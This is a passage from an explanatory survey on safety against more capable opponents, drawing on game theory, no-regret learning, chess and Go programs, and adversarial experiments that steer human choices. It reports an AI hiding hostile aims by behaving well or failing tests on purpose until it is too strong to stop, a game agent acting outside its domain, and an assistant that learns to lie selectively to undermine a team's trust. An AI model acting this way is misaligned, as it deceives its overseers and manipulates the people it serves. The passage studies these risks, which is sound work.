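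People can also easily define a domain too narrowly. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that can't win on the board, so it turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. An agent that can't guess a password might ask somebody who knows it. A proven limit on what an agent can do in a game therefore holds only if the agent can't act outside the game.

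### Does "it will find a way" prove too much?

If people answer every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligent agent will find a way around it, no evidence could count against their claims about the agent's powers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a theory cannot be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones, though they don't demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. Their main target is the book's claim that AI systems will have alien motives. They point out that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence.

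In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about AI testing with a religious response to the problem of evil. Some believers hold that God may have reasons beyond human understanding for allowing suffering that looks pointless. Bostrom argues that testing an AI in confinement before releasing it could fail to reveal hostile aims, because the AI might behave well, or deliberately fail the harder tests, until it was too strong to stop. Both arguments appeal to a superior mind to reject the usual inference from how things look to how they are.

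Danaher thinks this could lead to either of two conclusions. If good behaviour can never count as evidence of safety, an existing self-driving car might already be hiding its intelligence. People could reject that as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or take it seriously, in which case they should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher objects that the debate gives great weight to merely possible scenarios.

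How much people should trust a test of a system's behaviour depends on how capable the system is, which researchers have to investigate separately. A hostile system might fake good behaviour, as the lender's dishonest borrowers faked detailed plans. A system too weak to plan a deception will rarely pass a test by deceiving the testers, so passing is some evidence about its aims. But a superintelligent agent with hostile aims might pass as reliably as a friendly one, and the test then couldn't help people tell which kind they had.

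Yudkowsky answered the charge of unfalsifiability before the book came out. In his example, someone who believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G" can't predict either man's moves but does predict that Kasparov will win, so a loss would count against the belief. A commenter on the forum post *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* added that evidence changes probabilities and seldom refutes a belief outright. That is correct, but it answers the charge only if the believer can name an observation that would lower the probability.

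The claim that a superintelligent agent "will find a way" is too broad if no domain is specified. It would imply that the agent could beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe while playing by the rules, and that two such agents who wanted opposite things would both get their way. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies what the agent is trying to do, which channels it can act through and how long it has. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the computer scientists John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. According to *Chess and Informatics*, he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, although he lost a game. Levy was right about what computers could do in the ten years he had named, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

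## Can a simple rule be safe against an opponent of any intelligence?

Tic-tac-toe is not the only game in which a careful player is safe from any opponent. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that many others offer a guarantee of this kind. His minimax theorem covers games with two players, a finite number of strategies and payoffs that sum to zero, so that one player wins exactly what the other loses. In each such game, one player has a strategy that earns her at least some amount *v* on average, whatever the other does, and he has a strategy that holds her to *v*, whatever she does. These strategies may involve choosing at random. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is her average payoff when she plays *x* and he plays *y*, then

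max over *x* of [min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)] = *v*.

On the left side of the equation, she picks her strategy first and he responds, and on the right he picks first. Since the two sides are equal, she loses nothing if he knows her strategy, as long as he can't predict her random choices. Her guaranteed value is *v*.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two safes each night. One holds $3,000 and the other $1,000, and a thief who opens the unwatched safe takes what is in it. If the guard watches the larger safe with probability *q*, a thief who goes for that safe takes 3,000(1 − *q*) on average, and a thief who goes for the smaller one takes 1,000*q*. Both amounts are $750 when *q* = 3/4. No strategy can guarantee the guard a smaller average loss, because a thief who tries the larger safe a quarter of the time averages $750 wherever the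 guard is. The guard can follow this strategy by flipping two coins and watching the smaller safe only if both land heads. A superintelligent thief would do no better against this rule than a stupid one, even though the rule uses no information about the thief and almost no computation.

The rule doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A thief who went for the larger safe every night would still average $750, though a guard who noticed the habit could stop him completely. The rule is also much easier to follow than to find, and people may not manage to play the right strategy even in simple games. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) cites three older experiments in which people were not very good at playing their minimax strategy against a computer that played its own.

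### Copying whoever did better

Lending and trade are not zero-sum games, since both sides can gain. A lender can still calculate a guaranteed value by assuming the borrower only wants to hurt her, but this is often just what she gets by refusing to lend. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, looked for a simple rule that a perfectly rational opponent could not beat in such games. Their rule is to copy the opponent's last action if the opponent earned more than you in the last round, and otherwise to repeat your own.

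They studied symmetric games, in which two players have the same options and the same payoffs. They assumed a worst-case opponent who is infinitely patient, never makes a mistake, and knows both the imitator's rule and his first move. She tries to maximize her lead, which is her total payoff minus his. They proved that in games with a finite number of actions, her lead can grow without limit if and only if some of the actions form a set like rock, paper and scissors, in which every action does worse than some other action in the set.

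In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the imitator opens with rock and his opponent plays paper. She won, so he copies her paper in the second round and loses to scissors. He then copies her scissors in the third and loses to rock. She can keep winning this way forever. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, his total after a thousand rounds is −1,000, the worst possible. He could have guaranteed himself an average of zero by choosing among the three actions at random.

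Without such a loop, she runs out of ways to win. Each time she wins, he copies the action that beat him, so to win again she needs an action that beats the one he just copied. She can't get him to return to a weaker action, because he never copies an action that earned less than his own. In a game with ten actions and no loops, she can therefore win at most nine rounds.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 3 if both swerve, and both get 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other driver gets 4. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and his opponent goes straight, which puts her ahead by 3. From then on he goes straight too. She can either go straight, so that both get 0, or swerve and get 1 to his 4, so she can never gain on him again. Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable"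 in games like this, where the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. But an agent that played a million imitators could gain that lead once against each of them.

An imitator can do nearly as well as the opponent and still be exploited. Once he has switched to going straight, an opponent who also keeps going straight holds him to 0 a round, when he could have guaranteed himself at least 1 by always swerving. She gets 0 as well, so this makes sense only if she cares more about her lead than about her own payoff. If she wants the highest total for herself, she does best by swerving every time, and both then get 3 a round.

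Tit-for-tat is an even simpler rule: copy the opponent's last action, whether or not it succeeded. It became famous for its success in computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) shows that the rule is essentially unbeatable exactly when each action can be given a fixed score so that a player's lead in any round is the score of her action minus the score of her opponent's. Suppose a player using tit-for-tat starts with an action that scores 1, and his opponent plays actions that score 5, 2 and 7. He copies her one round late, so her leads are 5 − 1, 2 − 5 and 7 − 2. The 5s and 2s cancel when the leads are added, so her total lead is 7 − 1 = 6, which she could have gained in a single round.

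All symmetric games with two actions have this structure, including chicken. So do standard models of public goods, arms races and competition between two firms. Outside this class, it can matter a lot whether a player copies everything or only what succeeded. In a three-action game from the paper, an opponent can gain 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds by cycling through the actions. A player who copies only higher-scoring actions is safe, because he ends up on an action that no other action beats and stays there.

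Randomising extends the protection further. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) describes a rule called "copycat", developed by others, that can nearly match any opponent's average payoff in a symmetric two-player game. But the rule isn't simple, because the player has to solve a new zero-sum game in every round. It also requires that the opponent can't perfectly predict the player's next action.

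The restriction to two players is important. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three firms that sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, where each unit costs 10 to make. One firm is an imitator and currently produces nothing. The other two produce 22.5 units each and earn about 1,012 each, so the imitator produces 22.5 units in the next round. In that round, one of the pair floods the market with 68 units, which pushes the price just below cost, while its partner produces nothing. The partner's profit of zero is now the best result, so the imitator copies it and leaves the market again. Every two rounds, the pair makes nearly 2,000 and the imitator loses about 11. Two separate firms would have to trust each other to take turns flooding the market, but a single agent that controlled both would not need that trust.

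Small details of the rule can also matter, such as whether an imitator copies its rival when the two are tied. Suppose two firms sell identical goods at cost and make no profit. If one firm raises its price, it sells nothing, so the two are still tied. If the other copies on ties, it would then raise its price too. The first firm could then profit by undercutting it in small steps until both were selling at cost again, and then start over.

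### The experiment behind the theorem

The idea for the theorem came from an experiment in which Dürsch and colleagues had more than 600 people, most of them online, each run a firm for 40 rounds against a firm run by a computer program. Each side chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Each program followed one of five rules. One gave the best reply to the person's last output, and another gave the best reply to the person's whole record. A third tended to repeat outputs that had paid well, a fourth adjusted output by trial and error, and the fifth copied whichever firm had done better. The researchers added some randomness to make the rules harder to guess.

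People earned substantially more than the first four programs. The imitating program earned slightly more than the people it played, but both sides earned little. If each firm produces 36 units, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 1,296 a round. If one firm raises its output to 40, its own profit falls to 1,280 but its rival's falls to 1,152, so an imitator copies the higher output. Enough repetitions drive profits towards zero. People earned less than half as much against the imitator as against the best-reply and trial-and-error programs, and the imitator's own profits also fell over time.

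The simplest best-reply program was easy to lead, because anyone who adapts to an opponent gives the opponent a means of control. A person who produced 54 units every round could expect the program to settle at 27, which earned the person 1,458 a round and the program 729. One participant instead cycled through outputs of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42. The participant lost 108 in the round with 108 units because the price collapsed, but the program responded by producing nothing in the next round, when the participant's 70 units earned 2,660. Over the whole cycle, the participant could expect 1,520 a round, more than any constant output would have earned.

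### Learning from results

More sophisticated learners limit how much an opponent can exploit them. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the opponent. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

Such a learner must randomize, as Hartline (2026) shows with a short proof in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. If the learner follows a fixed rule without randomness, an adversary who knows the rule can set the payoff of the action the learner is about to choose to 0 and every other payoff to 1, so the learner never earns anything. But there is at least one action that the learner chooses in at most half the rounds, and playing that action every time would have earned 1 in at least half of them. A common remedy is to give each action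 a weight, increase that weight in proportion to how well the action pays, and choose actions with probabilities proportional to their weights.

A no-regret learner is safe from exploitation in the long run. It does almost as well as the best fixed action would have done, and against any mix of moves by the opponent, some fixed action earns at least the learner's guaranteed value. This is true in any game with fixed payoffs, even when the sides' interests partly coincide, but the opponent may still be able to steer the learner's choices.

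In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an opponent can get in this way. They call the opponent the optimizer and compare her winnings with her Stackelberg value, which is what she would get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, before the learner picks his best response. In the market experiment, the Stackelberg value is the 1,458 a round.

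Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. She plays a strategy very close to the one she would have committed to, and he learns to respond as she wants. She can't get more than her Stackelberg value, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero, if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. In a zero-sum game, that value equals her minimax value. When the learner has three or more actions, she can do better in some games against what the paper calls mean-based learners, which nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

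In the following game, which is the paper's example, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus, which Deng and colleagues make smaller as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

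Her Stackelberg value is 0. She would like him to play Right while she plays Bottom, which gives her 2. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, his best response is Middle, and she gets −2. If she commits to Bottom half the time or less, her average is at most 0 whichever column he chooses.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and he always picks the column with the best total so far. She plays Top for the first 500 rounds. Over those rounds, Left would have earned him 50, Right 0 and Middle −500, so he plays Left and she earns about 0. She then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. He stays with Left for about 50 rounds, until its total has dropped to 0, and then moves to Right. Middle would now earn him 1 a round, but he avoids it until the very end because its total is still negative. She earns 2 a round for about 450 rounds, or about 900 in total. As the bonus shrinks and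 the game lengthens, her average approaches 1 a round, although no commitment could have earned her more than 0.

He ends with no regret. He gained 50, lost 50 and then earned nothing, so his total is 0, and no single column would have earned him more. He also got his guaranteed value of 0, which he could have secured by playing Right throughout. The optimizer profited by steering him, but it didn't leave him with less than he could have guaranteed. However, he would have gained 450 by playing Middle in the rounds when he played Right.

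A no-swap-regret learner would find that opportunity. For each action it uses, it checks whether another action would have done better in those same rounds. In the long run, no such switch would have raised its average payoff. Deng and colleagues proved that no optimizer can get more than her Stackelberg value against such a learner, again apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero. This protection is computationally practical because any no-regret algorithm can be converted efficiently into a no-swap-regret one.

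Someone who trusts whichever source has the best overall record can be steered this way. She is harder to steer if she checks how each source has done in the particular situations where she relied on it. Nobody has shown that people's everyday habits meet even the weaker no-regret standard, so these theorems describe rules that people could adopt, not necessarily rules they already follow.

The guarantees also take time to work. For the method that increases weights, Hartline gives a limit on the average regret per round of

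2*h* √(ln *k* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of rounds, *k* is the number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and *h*. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the limit is about 0.07 after 1,000 rounds but 0.66 after ten. For a single decision it is above 1, which promises nothing, since no one can lose more than 1 anyway. A person who decides once whether to hand over her savings gets no protection from a theorem about long-run averages.

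Regret also leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. Suppose a dishonest borrower repays ten small loans and then defaults on a large one. The lender's regret would count the money she would have saved by refusing the large loan, but not the chance that refusing the first small loan would have sent the borrower elsewhere.

Later work extended the theory to more realistic games. In a Bayesian game, at least one side has private information, as when only the buyer knows how much she values the goods. Deng and colleagues report that earlier research on auctions found that a seller can earn more from a mean-based buyer than a single auction would bring. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) defined a new form of swap regret that a learner can minimise to keep the optimizer at her Stackelberg value. In an extensive-form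 game, such as poker, each round consists of several moves. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) identified a necessary and sufficient condition for preventing such manipulation in a class that includes Bayesian and extensive-form games. Efficient algorithms can meet this condition, but calculating how much of the relevant regret a player has built up from a record of play is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists.

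### Would a perfect reasoner do better?

All these rules respond to the past, but even better reasoning would not guarantee that a person is immune to influence as well as exploitation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to carry out, but he must report the result truthfully.

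Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions by designing an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and that half of the defendants it flags are innocent, but she still convicts all 60.

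No prosecutor could do better under these rules, however intelligent. The judge convicts only groups in which at least half are guilty, and with 30 guilty defendants those groups can contain at most 60 people. In general, if a share *p* of defendants is guilty and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least *t*, where *t* is larger than *p*, the prosecutor can get at most a share *p*/*t* of defendants convicted.

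The prosecutor hasn't exploited the judge. If she ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With his investigation, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. Her perfect reasoning keeps her from doing worse than she could without him, but he has designed the investigation so that she gains nothing from it.

She could do better by being less flexible. Suppose she publicly commits to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, and the prosecutor believes her. His best strategy is then to flag the 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones, and she is right about 97% of the time. Judged case by case, the commitment looks irrational, because she would sometimes acquit someone who was probably guilty. It works because it changes which investigation he chooses.

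The judge's calculation is also easy, whereas ideal Bayesian reasoning in general requires seeing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which no physical reasoner can do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that are still working out what follows from what. Each day, such a reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 on mathematical statements, and a share in a statement is worth 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Traders are procedures that decide each day what to buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if, across the outcomes that the reasoner's proofs have not yet ruled out, its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

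A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. "Efficiently computable" means the time a trader needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion, though theirs is far too slow for practical use.

A trader with more computing power may still win without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices a claim each day that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digits are so far along that no efficient procedure can find a pattern in them. The price should settle near 0.1. A trader that could calculate each digit in time could buy only the shares that will pay, and its winnings would grow forever. The criterion allows this because such a trader isn't efficient in the required sense.

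This standard of reasoning also sets no single limit on winnings that applies to all efficient traders. Each can win only a finite amount without risking unlimited losses, but that amount may be very large. An agent much better at mathematics than the reasoner could win a great deal before the reasoner's prices caught up. Even this demanding standard therefore offers little protection to a real person with limited money and decades, rather than unlimited time, to learn.

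### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The theorems hold for opponents of any intelligence (for logical induction, any efficient trader) because the mathematician specifies what the opponent can do before proving anything. The guard's $750 depends on there being two safes and one way into each. If a superintelligent thief knows a way to empty both at once, the calculation no longer applies. A no-regret learner needs to know less. It doesn't need a list of the opponent's moves beforehand, but it does need to know its own options and the most it could lose in a round, because its possible regret grows in proportion to that amount.

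All the rules also rely on accurate information about payoffs, either beforehand or after each round. An imitator has to know what his rival really earned. A rival who sold at a loss but reported a profit could lead him into bankruptcy if she had enough money to outlast him. If a fraudulent fund reports steady returns, an investor who learns from results has no regret by the reported figures, and so no reason to leave until the money is gone. The judge has to know how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If the prosecutor could secretly test each defendant ten times and report only the worst result, she would give his reports too much weight and could do worse than if she had ignored them.

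Finally, the opponent must not be able to change the rules, and even a small change can be costly. With a hidden camera in the guard's office, the thief could see how the two coins landed and take an average of $1,500 a night instead of $750.

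## What happens when machines outplay people or are trained to steer their choices?

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies against colleagues and visitors. It looked for habits in a person's recent choices of heads or tails and guessed that those habits would continue. He reported in *SEER, A Sequence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) that it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. If people had chosen at random, the machine would have had less than a one in ten billion chance of doing that well.

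His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a smaller version with only 16 bits of memory. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether she had changed her choice between them. For each situation, the machine stored whether she had kept or changed her choice the last two times it came up. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted she would do it again. Otherwise it made a random prediction.

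People who tossed a coin would have broken even against either machine. Hagelbarger's opponents lost about 0.065 a round, with each round worth 1. The machines exploited people by finding patterns they don't notice in their own choices, which took almost no intelligence. Shannon's machine was predictable too. A player who kept track of its memory could do the same thing twice in a given situation and the opposite the third time, when the machine was sure to guess wrong. By repeating this, she would win half the rounds for certain and half of the rest by luck, or three in four overall.

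### Winning at poker without studying the opponent

A machine can also beat people without looking for their habits. In 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against four leading professionals. Its builders, Brown and Sandholm (2018), report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by $1,766,250 in chips, or about $14.70 a hand, where the larger compulsory bet was $100. A player who immediately folded every hand would lose $75 a hand on average.

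When players alternate seats, this form of poker is a symmetric zero-sum game, so perfect play guarantees each side at least breaking even on average. The professionals did much worse than that. Libratus approximated the minimax strategy without modeling how they played, and each night it used their bets to find and fix weaknesses in its own play.

A minimax player only breaks even at matching pennies, but in poker many mistakes cost money even when the other player isn't looking for them. Someone who calls a large bet with a hopeless hand will lose money against almost anybody. So Libratus outplayed the professionals without exploiting them in the strict sense, and hiding their habits from it wouldn't have helped them.

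### Giving up a rook or a queen

Chess can be used to measure how large a disadvantage a stronger player can overcome. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, and its developers run versions that start the game without a knight, a rook or the queen. A perfect opponent would almost certainly win from such a position, so a person who loses has missed a win, though she may have had no practical way to find it.

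Strong chess programs used to be poor at this kind of game. They rate each move by the opponent's best reply, and when a program is a queen down, nearly every move loses by that measure. A forum discussion, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, considers a position in which one side must either give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmate. Both moves lose against perfect play, but giving up the rook is like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares Leela's unusual style to looking for patterns in rock-paper-scissors instead of choosing at random.

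The developers adapted the program to human error in two ways. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which was to train the program's neural network further on games in which it gave up a knight against another program that imitated strong human players. The second was to change how the program searches ahead. A program like Leela explores possible continuations and spends more time on the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. The longer it searches, the better the replies it predicts, until it rates every trap as useless. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the ordinary search won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000.

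In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) removed this problem with a small change. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program stops revising its estimate of how likely each reply is. It keeps drawing replies, including bad ones, in those proportions while still improving its own moves, so the imagined opponent stays fallible however long the program searches. The win rate kept rising as the program searched more positions, from 37% with 100 to 58% with 800 and 82% with 20,000. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online, enough to turn an even score into about 70%.

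Most of the results against people come from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers a tournament with prize money and online games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the scores of matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the most recent test, a $300 challenge in which the program started without its queen and the human started without a knight. In the table, a draw counts as half a point for each side, and the times are each player's starting allowance plus the seconds added per move.

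| Program's handicap | Human opponents | Time | Score, program to humans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 | Marcogio9 |
| Knight | Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, up to international master | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
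| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight challenge. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 blitz games, and most of them scored far below even. A very strong grandmaster therefore needs a handicap of about a queen for a knight to make a blitz match even. The handicap needed in slow games is much smaller. Kaufman estimates that rook odds make a fair match for an international master rated about 2400, and knight odds for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

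More time to think helped people greatly. At rook odds, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in the blitz games against grandmasters but only 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes while the program still moved at blitz speed. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to win, so even one extra second per move made a noticeable difference.

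Chess players have a heuristic for positions like these: exchange pieces when you are ahead. It still worked in Jerusalem, where the five human wins came from simplifying into endgames that the program couldn't hold. Such endgames were hard to reach because the program keeps the position complicated, or blocks it so that the human can't make progress without giving material back, and waits for mistakes. In each win, the human played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. They mostly lost through deep complications that masters can usually work out given enough time, rather than through obvious blunders.

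This exploitation is general. The program has no information specific to Nakamura, but its developers built in a model of a strong player who sometimes makes mistakes. The program can also be exploited. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a human win against the knight-odds version using a line of play about 250 years old.

These results weaken the argument that a large head start in resources would keep people safe from a more capable opponent. They also suggest that the head start helps much more when people have time to use it. Outside chess, an agent might be able to deny them that time.

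### When amateurs beat superhuman programs

Go programs have been stronger than any human since about 2017, yet some of them lose to tricks that a good amateur can learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. After training, it won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

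The adversary isn't good at Go. A human amateur can beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats every human who plays normally. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked online version of KataGo without a computer's help.

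KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. All three helped against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries still won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

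So a player can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that a much worse player can exploit. A superintelligent agent might have such weaknesses too. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's by playing an enormous number of games against a copy that didn't change. People could hardly count on having a copy of a hostile agent to practise on, or on the agent leaving the weakness unfixed after a loss.

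People have some protection against this kind of attack. KataGo kept making the same mistake because playing did not change its network, whereas a person who loses money to a trick tends to remember it. Nobody can make one person play a million games, either. But an adversary could get around both difficulties by building a model of how people learn and practising on that instead.

### Practising on a model of the person

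Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) carried out this plan in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each person's next choice from earlier choices and their results. They then trained an adversary to steer this model, so it could try many strategies without involving real people. Finally, they used the adversary on new people. The networks were tiny by today's standards. The model of human choice had at most ten computing units.

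In the simplest of their three tasks, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. To prevent it from simply rewarding the target every time, the researchers required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. They trained the model on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

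The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. It put early rewards on the target until the person preferred it, then put rewards on the other square in rounds when she was unlikely to choose it. Those rewards counted towards the 25, but she learned nothing from them. When people tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try at the other square, the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round, when they were likely to miss it.

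The adversaries gained most of their power from being tuned to how a particular opponent learned, and they worked poorly against a different kind of learner. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model of human choice to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time.

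The adversary steered people into choosing the target 70% of the time, but this doesn't show that it exploited them. Anyone who chose the same square throughout, even the target, was guaranteed exactly 25 rewards whatever the adversary did. Choosing by coin toss would also have earned 25 rewards on average, with the target chosen 50% of the time, though few people would think of doing this in a game that seems to reward learning.

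In the next task, people saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press a key for the common ones, which made up 90% of the total, and hold back for the rare ones. The adversary could change only when the rare shapes appeared, and it couldn't see how anyone responded. The researchers built the model from the responses of 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The adversary spread the rare shapes through the task but placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for random order. That is an increase of nearly a quarter, but only about two more errors across 350 shapes. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

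The last task involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner then returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. A person who invested 10 units would get back 7.5 if the partner returned a quarter and 15 if the partner returned half. A person who never invested was guaranteed 200 units over the ten rounds.

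The adversary played the partner, who decides how much to repay people for their investments. After collecting data from 232 people whose partner made random repayments, the researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The selfish version, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first to gain their trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. The fair version, tested on 155 people, also began by building trust, but it encouraged people to invest more so that there would be more to share, and it left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than random repayments did. A machine that has learned how people respond can therefore help or harm them, depending on the goal it is trained for.

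In all three tasks, the adversary controlled either all the feedback people received or the order of everything they saw, which a stranger in ordinary life could seldom do. People also had no one to ask and nowhere else to go, and they were playing for cents. Someone with her savings at stake might pay closer attention, though a real adversary could also prepare for longer. In the two-square task, the adversary steered its own model to the target 76% of the time but real people only 70%, so an adversary with a more accurate model might have steered people more often. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to get, because an adversary pushes people into situations that never arose in the ordinary data, where a model's predictions are least reliable.

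People differ in how easily such an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used very small networks, which are easier to interpret, to study the first two tasks. They examined which preference a person's choices tend to settle on when the same result keeps recurring. Under the adversary, the preference that followed unrewarded rounds reversed. About 36% of people resisted, and these people had been nearly indifferent between the options to begin with. People's starting tendencies predicted their susceptibility fairly well (correlation −0.60). The researchers propose checking the records of online services for signs of such steering. This seems worth trying, but real services offer many more choices than two squares, and people use them for many reasons.

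### An adviser that lies selectively

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether being able to compare notes makes groups safer than individuals. Twenty-five teams of three university students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly, so it did best by knowing whom to trust.

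For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time. After that, it decided in each round whether to lie by predicting how a lie would affect the team's trust in later rounds. When it lied, it sided with the most accurate student so far if that student was wrong on the current question, so the lie had the support of someone the team had reason to believe.

Thirteen teams faced an assistant that had learned its model of trust from data on other teams, and their scores fell significantly (*p* < 0.01; chance alone would produce so large a fall less than 1% of the time). The other twelve faced one that used a simpler psychological model, in which trust depends on counts of past successes and failures. Their scores also fell, but not significantly (*p* = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant, which suggests that a better model of people made the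 lies more harmful.

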